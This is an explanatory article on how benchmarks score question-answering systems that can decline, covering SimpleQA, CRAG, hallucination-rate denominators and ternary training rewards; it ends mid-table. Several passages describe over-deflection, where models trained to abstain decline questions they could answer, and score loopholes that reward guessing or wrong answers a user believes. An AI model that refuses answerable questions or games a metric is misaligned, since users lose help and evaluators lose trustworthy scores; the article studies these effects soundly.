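# Scoring question-answering systems that can decline to answer

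## Right answers, wrong answers and deflections: the basic counts

Most question-answering systems today run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt. Such a system can give the right answer, give a wrong one, or decline to answer. A deflection is a response that gives no answer because the system lacks the knowledge or the evidence. Papers also call it abstention, "not attempted", "missing" or IDK, for "I don't know". The usual test score, accuracy, is the share of all questions that the system gets right, so deflections and wrong answers both score zero.

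Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that every model receives under the same conditions. Here the tasks are questions with reference answers. A grader, either a person or another language model, labels each response, and the labels add up to a score. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer.

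### What counts as a deflection

Wei and colleagues illustrate their labels by asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted (a deflection) |

A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer. A response that tells the user to look it up online counts as "not attempted". That label covers any response that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, so the count can include some responses that are not deflections in the strict sense. *Cortex* (2026), which uses SimpleQA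 with its own grading prompt, also gives a single letter to admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim.

A system may deflect because it lacks either knowledge or evidence. Lack of evidence arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model can use both the passages and what it learned in training. In the strict form of this set-up, it is instructed to use only the passages, so it should decline when they do not support an answer, even if it could make a good guess. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that neither a deflection nor an unsupported answer gives users what they asked for, but they consider deflection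 the better failure when the evidence is insufficient. After a deflection, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

Refusing a harmful request is different from deflection, although researchers often call both "abstention". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines the term as any refusal to answer. It groups the reasons for abstaining under the query (which may be ambiguous or have no known answer), the model's own knowledge, and human values. Deflection covers only the first two groups. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know the answer, and whether it should reply doesn't depend on its chance of being right.

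Training can merge safety refusals with admissions of ignorance. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) teach a model to abstain with responses such as "I cannot comply" or "I do not know", and treat both as one conservative behaviour. This probably matters little on a benchmark of harmless trivia. On a mixed set of questions, however, a reader could not tell from a high abstention rate alone whether it came from strict safety training or a lack of knowledge.

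Customer-support departments use "deflection rate" in a different sense. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, defines deflection as the percentage of requests that customers complete by self-service and that live representatives would otherwise handle. Companies want a high rate because a call to a representative costs roughly $5 to $10, while a chatbot session that resolves the request costs about 50 cents. The formula varies by organisation, but sessions that end in a resolution generally raise the rate and sessions that end with a human lower it. Copilot Studio counts a session as resolved when the customer answers "Yes" to a closing question about whether the reply helped, or does not respond to it. A chatbot can therefore score better by giving a wrong answer that the customer believes than by saying "I don't know" and transferring the customer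 to a representative.

### The counts and the rates

Let n be the number of questions, c the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a (for "abstentions") the number of deflections. If these are the only labels, c + i + a = n. Some benchmarks add a label for partly correct answers. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall, counts "25" as partially correct when the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8.

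Accuracy, c/n, is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. Coverage, (c + i)/n, is the share it answers, and the deflection rate, a/n, is the share it declines. Attempted accuracy, c/(c + i), is the share of its answers that are right. It is also called precision or, in the SimpleQA paper, "correct given attempted". Accuracy is coverage multiplied by attempted accuracy, so it can fall even when attempted accuracy rises, because the system answers fewer questions. The wrong-answer share is i/n. The net score, (c − i)/n, subtracts wrong answers from right ones; Wen and colleagues list it as "effective reliability".

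The following example shows how these rates change as a model becomes more cautious. Suppose that in setting A the model answers all 100 questions, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. In settings B and C, an instruction makes it more cautious, which affects only which answers it withholds, not what those answers would have been. In setting B it withholds 35 answers, of which 30 would have been wrong and 5 right. In setting C it withholds 65, of which 45 would have been wrong and 20 right. The last column of the table adds a system that deflects every question.

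| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Always deflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | c | 50 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Incorrect answers | i | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Deflections | a | 0 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Accuracy | c/n | 50% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Coverage | (c + i)/n | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Deflection rate | a/n | 0% | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Attempted accuracy | c/(c + i) | 50% | 69% | 86% | undefined |
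| Wrong-answer share | i/n | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | i/(c + i) | 50% | 31% | 14% | undefined |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | i/(n − c) | 100% | 36% | 7% | 0% |
| Net score | (c − i)/n | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

A has the highest accuracy and C the lowest, 20 points apart. All three settings use the same model with the same knowledge and differ only in how often it withholds an answer, so a reader who saw only the accuracy row would wrongly conclude that A has more knowledge. A deflection never counts as correct, even if the withheld answer would have been right, which is why Jackson and colleagues object that correct-answer rates reward attempting every question. There is also a formal proof that right-or-wrong grading never favours deflection.

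Attempted accuracy reverses the order, but a system could score 100% on it by answering only the question it was surest of and getting it right. A system that never answers is useless, yet its wrong-answer share is a perfect 0%.

### Three hallucination rates

Many papers report wrong answers as a "hallucination rate", but their denominators differ. Moratelli and colleagues divide by all questions. Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, contains questions about images and documents, along with retrieved evidence. They count every response the grader marks incorrect as a hallucination, so their hallucination rate is the wrong-answer share. Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the deflection rate add up to 100%.

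*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores its test of short factual questions by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, i/(c + i). It counts as wrong any answer that the grader cannot verify. A model could lower this rate by refusing questions that look difficult, so the paper also reports the refusal rate and the share of correct answers.

AA-Omniscience divides i by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly, which gives i/(n − c). *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, uses the same kind of ratio. It counts refusals as incorrect responses, then takes the share of incorrect responses that are not refusals. From here on, "hallucination rate" without qualification means i/(n − c).

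Setting B thus has a hallucination rate of 20%, 31% or 36%, depending on whose definition one applies. Real results can differ by much more, and the choice can even reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from early 2024, got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong and did not attempt the other 75.3%. For its larger sibling, Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 23.5%, 36.9% and 39.6%. The three formulas applied to these results give:

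| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20% | 37% |
| Answers given | 79% | 61% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 21% | 48% |

Haiku hallucinates less than Opus by two of the three definitions and more by the third. All the figures are correct, but they measure different things. Dividing wrong answers by all questions shows how often a user will get a wrong answer, and dividing them by the answers given shows how likely an answer is to be wrong. The AA-Omniscience ratio shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a system that always answers scores 100% whether it gets one question in a hundred wrong or ninety-nine.

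The unit can vary as well as the denominator. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often code-writing models refer to software packages that do not exist. It reports both the share of package references that are invented and the share of all responses that contain at least one. A refusal contains no references, so it lowers the second rate but does not affect the first. Refusal rates ranged from 1.27% to 31.51%, a wide enough spread to affect a comparison of the models.

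Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, and it names Tokyo as the host. The answer is false but, by their definition, not a hallucination. Moratelli and colleagues use the word for every incorrect response, though they concede that in some cases the model may have relied on the wrong passage. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and deflected responses avoids most of this problem, because readers can then compute the rate they prefer.

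### What a combined score has to settle

To report a single score, a benchmark's designers have to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, a deflection earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. With c right answers and i wrong answers on n questions, the average score is (c − p·i)/n. This equals accuracy when p is 0 and the net score when p is 1.

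In the worked example, the setting with the highest score depends only on the penalty for a wrong answer. A leads when the penalty is below one sixth of a point. B leads from there up to 1, where it ties with C, and C leads between 1 and 6. Above 6, a system that never answers beats all three, because even C's five wrong answers subtract more points than its 30 right answers add. The right penalty depends on what a wrong answer does to the person who receives it, so the counts can't determine it. Wei and colleagues accept that any value is "somewhat arbitrary" and specific to a particular use.

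Scorers also need to decide whether each deflection was appropriate. B and C have the same net score, but C withheld 20 right answers and B only 5. These are over-deflections, where the system declined a question it could have answered correctly. We can count them here only because setting A shows what the model would have answered, which an ordinary test doesn't record when the system deflects.

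Researchers often judge a deflection by whether the question should be answered, rather than by whether the model would have answered it correctly. Wen and colleagues define over-abstention as the share of questions a model declined, out of those that humans labeled as ones it should answer. If all 100 questions in the worked example have known answers, this formula gives 35% for B and 65% for C. But most of those deflections replaced answers that would have been wrong.

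Bang and colleagues make a similar assumption in HalluLens. They generate questions from Wikipedia, presume that the models saw the material in training, and count every refusal as a false refusal. Of the 13 models they tested, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it answered, 26.84%, but it declined 56.77% of the questions. GPT-4o declined 4.13% and got 45.15% of its answers wrong, but it answered more of the full set of questions correctly, 52.59% against 31.62%. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many right answers the Llama model withheld, so its refusals may have been excessive or may have fairly reflected what it could recall.

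Retrieval makes the judgement easier, because the designers of a test control the evidence and know when it is insufficient. *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark built on invented news events, removes different parts of the evidence and checks whether models deflect. Models did this best when all the relevant information was missing, and worst when the passage with the answer remained but the fact linking it to the question was missing. For most models, success on questions with sufficient evidence went with somewhat lower success on versions with the linking fact removed or the question altered, so a good score for answering is poor evidence that a model will decline when it should.

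## SimpleQA: one score from accuracy and precision

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and its three labels are now common in tests of factual recall. Other researchers had already counted deflections separately, but SimpleQA "quickly became an industry standard". *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's corrected version of the benchmark, makes this assessment. To rank models by one number, Wei and colleagues combined accuracy and attempted accuracy into an F-score. This score discourages guessing less than one might expect, because a model can raise it by giving answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

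### Writing and checking the questions

OpenAI hired people to write the questions. Each writer supplied an answer and a link to a web page that supported it, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Finally, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, for example because reputable sources gave different dates for the same event.

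To make the questions hard, the writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one of the answers was incorrect. A question that all four models declined didn't qualify. This probably tilts the set towards questions that OpenAI's models answer incorrectly, although Anthropic's Claude models, which weren't used in the selection, also scored low.

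### The F-score and its implied threshold

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy, c/n, and attempted accuracy, c/(c + i). The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it lies closer to the smaller one. Here it gives

F = 2 / (n/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c / (n + c + i) = 2c / (2c + 2i + a).

In the worked example, the F-score is 100/200 = 0.50 in setting A, 90/165 = 0.55 in B and 60/135 = 0.44 in C. A system that always deflects scores 0. If a system never deflects, its F-score equals its accuracy.

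The implied threshold follows from the middle form of the equation. Suppose a system is about to deflect on a question that it would answer correctly with probability q. If it answers instead, the numerator rises by 2q on average. The denominator rises by exactly 1, because the system has given one more answer, right or wrong. Answering raises the expected score when

(2c + 2q) / (n + c + i + 1) > 2c / (n + c + i),

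which simplifies to q > c/(n + c + i), or q > F/2. A system can't know its final F-score while it is still answering, but on a large question set one response barely changes F, so F/2 works as a fixed cut-off.

The model withholds 35 answers in setting B that it gives in setting A. Of these, 5 (14%) would have been right, which is below B's threshold of 27%, so withholding them raises the score. In setting C, the model withholds 30 more answers, half of which would have been right, so withholding them lowers the score.

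Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed one half, and it is lower for weaker models. The launch results, now only of historical interest, illustrate this. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the threshold, which is half the F-score.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
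| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions. If it had guessed at all of those and got 5% of them right, its share of wrong answers would have risen from 19.6% to 91.1%, yet its F-score would have risen from 8.2 to 8.9. GPT-4o-mini had similar results in practice. It answered almost every question and got 90.5% of the questions wrong, but still had a higher F-score than Haiku.

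Wei and colleagues knew that the score had a loophole, and they credit the computer scientist Adam Kalai with identifying it. Their appendix shows that guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure of its answer, whatever its results so far. Guessing can also help at lower confidence, because 50% is the highest the threshold can be. For every model they tested, the threshold was below 23%.

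The F1 score used in classification has the same property. For a spam filter, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that is flagged). This equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of spam messages and the number of flags. Flagging one more message adds 1 to the denominator whether or not the message is spam, so the filter should flag a message whenever the probability that it is spam exceeds half the filter's F1. SimpleQA's score uses n in place of the number of spam messages, as if the system ought to answer every question.

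A threshold helps only if a model can judge its own chance of being right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state a confidence along with each answer, the models consistently overstated it. A model that relied on its stated confidence would therefore answer some questions on which its real chance of being right was below F/2. When the researchers instead asked each question 100 times, the frequency of the most common answer was a better guide, and for o1-preview it roughly matched the share of answers that were right.

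### SimpleQA Verified and the latest scores

SimpleQA had more serious faults than the 3% estimate suggests. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and nearly a third of all answers were dates. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. First they allowed only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They then dropped questions whose source publishers restrict AI companies' use of their pages, which left 1,855, and balanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218. Next they removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources, which left 1,073, and finally they discarded some that leading models all answered correctly. When choosing between questions, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

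They also changed the grading. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 as incorrect, but the new one accepts it. Adding the ranges raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted, whereas the original grader instructions treated it as incorrect. This also raises F slightly, because an incorrect response adds 2 to the denominator and one counted as not attempted adds 1.

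Some pairs of models in the 2025 results have nearly equal F-scores but behave very differently. In this selection, the incorrect share is the share attempted minus the share correct.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Deflected | Attempted accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
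| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have F-scores a tenth of a point apart, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. When Opus 4 did answer, it was correct about as often as GPT-5.

Scores have risen since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. In 2026, DeepSeek published a comparison alongside its V4 Pro model, with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for V4 Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 45.3% for GPT-5.4, 38.1% for GLM-5.1 and 36.9% for Kimi K2.6. These scores span almost 39 points, and the best model still missed about a quarter of the questions, so the benchmark still separates strong models, but only when they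 work from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as web search scored close to 100%.

It is less clear what differences between the models the scores reflect. DeepSeek reports accuracy, which falls when a model deflects, and deflection rates vary widely. The research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark in *SimpleQA Verified*. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Some of the 29-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore reflect caution, but accuracy alone can't show how much.

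Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has dealt with this by telling models, in an instruction added to every question, that this is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. It chose the wording by trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it tested again, the average deflection rate fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI withdrew its older scores. With so few deflections, accuracy, attempted accuracy and the F-score are almost equal, which makes comparisons of what models can recall fairer. But the new scores do not measure whether a model declines when it should. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SimpleQA Verified among the 59 benchmarks behind its index of general model capability, for which a test of recall is probably more useful than a test of declining.

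### The QA Score and c@1

Two older measures also give a single number without a stated penalty. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) proposed the QA Score in *Learning When Not to Answer*. It is the harmonic mean of attempted accuracy and coverage. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) proposed c@1 in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*. It extends accuracy by giving each deflection partial credit equal to the system's own accuracy, c/n, so the formula is (c + a·c/n)/n.

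| Measure | A | B | C | Implied threshold in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 27% |
| QA Score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | None: even a wrong answer raises the score |
| c@1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 33% |

Godin and colleagues worked on systems that answer by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. In their sample from the graph behind Amazon's Alexa, the system could not reach an answer within the allowed number of steps for 15.6% of questions, though earlier tests had assumed that it always could. They trained a system with a positive reward for a right answer, a negative reward for a wrong answer and zero for declining. On a public dataset, a system trained without the option to decline answered every question and got 24.75% right. The new system answered 58% of the questions and got 40% of those right. Its accuracy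 was only 1.3 points lower, and it answered 35% of all questions wrongly instead of 75%. The QA Score rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

This was a real improvement, and the QA Score rose. But an earlier system that answered every question, 32.9% of them correctly, scored even higher, at 0.50. Coverage counts every answer, right or wrong, so replacing a deflection with a wrong answer raises coverage. It also lowers attempted accuracy and leaves accuracy unchanged. When attempted accuracy is higher than coverage, the QA Score rises as a result, at least on a large question set. In setting C, attempted accuracy is 86% and coverage is 35%. If the model replaced 20 of its deflections with wrong answers, its QA Score would rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

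With c@1, a wrong answer can never raise the score. Answering adds q to the expected number of right answers but gives up the credit for one deflection. On a large question set, answering raises the expected score when q exceeds c/(n + a), which is 50% in setting A, 33% in B and 18% in C. For a system that answers everything, this threshold equals its accuracy. At 90% accuracy, such a system should start to withhold answers that are less than 90% likely to be right under c@1, but only those less than 45% likely to be right under the F-score.

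Peñas and Rodrigo recommend c@1 for reading-comprehension tests in which each question has several options and one right answer. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. For a system in setting A, such a guess lowers the expected c@1 but leaves the expected F-score unchanged. The weakness of c@1 is that the credit for declining doesn't depend on which questions the system declines. Declining a question it would have got wrong differs from declining one it would have got right only in the effect on c. A and C also have the same c@1, although A gives ten times as many wrong answers.

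### Arguments for and against averaging

The main advantage of the F-score is that nobody has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. It also gives little reward for answering only the surest question. On a 100-question test, one correct answer and 99 refusals earn perfect attempted accuracy but an F-score of 2/101, or about 0.02. On the net score, all eight models in the SimpleQA launch table fall below zero, so a program that declined all 4,326 questions would have come first with a score of zero. A benchmark that a program can win by never answering is not much use for comparing models, and an average like F avoids that result on hard questions.

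The F-score still penalizes wrong answers, but the penalty is implicit in the formula, where few readers will look for it. With a fixed penalty of p points, answering raises the expected score when q exceeds p/(1 + p). Setting this equal to the F-score's threshold, F/2, gives p = F/(2 − F). At the margin, the F-score therefore penalizes a wrong answer by 0.04 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.29 for o1-preview. It is hard to see why an error should harm a user less when it comes from a weaker model. The penalty also depends on the other questions in the set. Harder questions lower F, so a model with a 20% chance of being right on a question might score higher by declining if the benchmark is easy and by guessing if it is hard.

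For many uses, the cap on the implied penalty is a bigger problem. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 only when F is 1, so no F-score can represent cases where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. This matters for research on training models to deflect. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) train a short sequence of numbers that is placed before each question and makes a language model more likely to say "I don't know". They test the method on five sets of questions, including SimpleQA, and report a generally higher F-score than with prompting alone. With SimpleQA's formula, a higher F-score can come from fewer wrong answers or from more guessing, so readers need the counts of correct, incorrect and declined answers to interpret the result.

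A fixed penalty for wrong answers closes the loophole, but it can make a positive score hard to achieve. Wei and colleagues point out that with a 9-point penalty, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its answers are right. None of the models they tested came close to that.

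## CRAG: subtracting wrong answers, and training models on the result

CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented systems that Meta published in 2024, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. This makes the penalty for wrong answers explicit, whereas in the F-score it is implicit in the formula. Researchers have since used the same scoring as a reward for training models. This training sharply reduces wrong answers but usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and some models trained this way decline to answer almost everything.

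### The questions and the labels

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 4,409 questions in English about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. They fall into eight types.

| Type | Share | What a question might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 27% | A person's date of birth |
| Simple with a condition | 16% | A share price on a given date |
| Set | 9% | The continents in the southern hemisphere |
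| Comparison | 12% | Whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing first |
| Aggregation | 11% | The number of Oscars Meryl Streep has won |
| Multi-hop | 9% | The cast of Ang Lee's latest film |
| Heavy post-processing | 4% | The number of days Thurgood Marshall spent on the Supreme Court |
| False premise | 12% | The title of Taylor Swift's rap album (she has not made one) |

Each question comes with up to 50 web pages, which the researchers saved from a search engine when they collected the question. They also built databases with 2.6 million entities for systems to query. In Task 1 a system gets five web pages, in Task 2 it also gets the databases, and in Task 3 it gets the databases and all 50 pages. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 50 pages contain the answer to 85% of the questions, and that the top five contain the answer to about 69%. They consider the gap useful because it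 lets them test whether a system admits that it doesn't know.

Human graders label each answer perfect (1 point), acceptable (0.5), missing (0) or incorrect (−1). An acceptable answer is useful despite minor errors. The "missing" label covers declining to answer, empty responses after a system error, and requests to clarify the question. When a question has a false premise, systems are instructed to reply "invalid question", which counts as correct, while "I don't know" earns 0.

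Automatic grading is simpler because it merges "perfect" and "acceptable" into "accurate", worth 1 point. Two language models grade the answers, and the benchmark reports the average of their results. The score is then the net score, which Yang and colleagues call truthfulness.

### When answering pays

With a fixed penalty of p points and a probability q of being right, answering earns q − p(1 − q) points on average. Deflecting earns nothing, so answering pays when

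q − p(1 − q) > 0, which simplifies to q > p/(1 + p).

CRAG's penalty of 1 implies a threshold of one half. Unlike the F-score's threshold, this one doesn't depend on how well the system does on other questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit the rule to Chow (1970). AA-Omniscience also uses a penalty of 1, while other tests vary the penalty and tell the model its value.

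Half credit for acceptable answers raises the threshold for answering. Let q₁ be the probability of a perfect answer and q₂ the probability of an acceptable one. Answering then earns q₁ + q₂/2 − (1 − q₁ − q₂) on average, which is positive when q₁ + ¾q₂ > ½. If a system can give an acceptable answer at best, it should answer only when its chance of doing so exceeds two thirds. If that chance is 60%, answering loses 0.1 points on average under human grading but gains 0.2 under automatic grading, so the system should decline under human grading and answer under automatic grading.

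In the worked example, settings B and C both have a net score of 25%. The model gives 30 answers in B that it withholds in C. Half of them are right, so the points lost by withholding them equal the penalties avoided.

B and C tie because those 30 answers together added nothing to the net score, but a setting between B and C could score differently. Suppose that 15 of the answers were 80% likely to be right and the other 15 only 20% likely. A system that could tell them apart would give the first 15 and withhold the rest, for an expected net score of 34%.

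A system that declines every question scores 0, so it beats any system that gives more wrong answers than right ones, as it would have on SimpleQA. Of the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested without documents, five scored below zero. FLAN-T5, an older Google model, declined 81.9% of the questions and got 9.4% right and 8.7% wrong, for a score of 0.7. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B Chat, which got 22.3% right and 28.7% wrong.

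### Results on CRAG

These results from 2024 are history, but they show how accuracy and the net score can disagree. All figures are percentages from automatic grading.

| Model and material | Accurate | Incorrect | Missing | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, question only | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 1 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 2 | 41.3 | 25.1 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
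| GPT-4 Turbo, Task 3 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, question only | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, Task 3 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo was most accurate in Task 3, but its net score was best with no documents. Compared with the question-only run, it answered another 26.7% of the questions in Task 3. The share of questions it got right rose by 10.1 points and the share it got wrong by 16.6, so only about 38% of the net increase in answers was right. The net score fell because that is below its threshold of one half, but the F-score would have risen from 0.46 to 0.50 because its threshold was only about 23% for the question-only run. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant passages for the extra errors.

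They also put the questions to five commercial products, which searched the live web, and had people grade the responses.

| Product | Perfect | Acceptable | Incorrect | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 49.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 |
| Meta SG | 52.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 41.4 |
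| Perplexity.ai | 55.8 | 8.8 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 34.9 |

ChatGPT Plus and Meta's system, Meta SG, are a real example of the tie between B and C. ChatGPT Plus gave a perfect or acceptable answer to 73.1% of the questions and Meta SG to 62.2%, but ChatGPT Plus also gave more wrong answers. Users who can check an answer would probably prefer ChatGPT Plus, and users who can't might prefer Meta SG.

Later CRAG scores come from papers testing new methods. *PrismRAG* (2025) reports 59.1% correct, 24.9% hallucinated and 16.0% refused for its baseline, and 62.1%, 22.9% and 15.1% for its own method. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The reported net scores and wrong-answer shares imply that o3 got 66.3% right, 33.1% wrong and deflected on 0.6%, while GPT-5 got 67.0% right, 24.7% wrong and deflected on 8.3%. The two models are almost equally accurate, but their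 net scores are 9 points apart. Scores from different papers can't be ranked together, because the systems had different documents and graders.

CRAG-MM, a follow-up with questions about images, keeps the scores of 1, 0 and −1 but adds a rule for conversations. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that two wrong answers in a row end the conversation, and every later answer counts as missing. This changes the threshold for answering after a wrong answer. If a system expects to earn V more points from the rest of the conversation, another error forfeits them, so answering raises its expected score only when q > (1 + V)/(2 + V). When V is 1, the threshold is two thirds. A system that expects to lose points should guess more readily, because a second error ends its losses.

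### The same score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining earns no more than a wrong answer, so training does not encourage it. A ternary reward has separate values for answering correctly, declining and answering incorrectly.

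Godin and colleagues had used a three-valued reward in 2019 for their knowledge-graph system, with values of 10, 0 and −0.1. On the sample from Alexa's graph, the system went from answering every question to answering 40% of them. Its attempted accuracy rose from 16.8% to 38.9%, while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Their results also show that a trained system may not follow the threshold its rewards imply. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 10, answering scores better on average than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1%, yet the system declined most questions. When the researchers cut the reward for a right answer to 0.625, it answered almost nothing, although the threshold was only 14%. Declining was probably easier to learn, because a "no answer" option was available at every step, while a right answer required finding a path through the graph.

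Wei, Yang and colleagues applied rewards of +1, 0 and −1 to language models. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one deflection and three wrong answers. A binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else gives all four responses −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the ternary reward, the average is −0.75, so the deflection, which scores 0, becomes more likely. If the three answers are right instead, the average is 0.75 and the deflection becomes less likely. Training favors neither answering nor deflecting when right and wrong answers are equally common, so the threshold is again one half. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same result and objects that the threshold stays fixed however difficult the questions are.

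The researchers trained their models on CRAG and compared the ternary reward with prompting alone, fine-tuning on the reference answers, and a binary reward. They also compared it with R-Tuning, a method meant to teach the model the limits of its knowledge. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. The table shows CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, when it was given retrieved documents.

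| Method | Right | Wrong | Deflected | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
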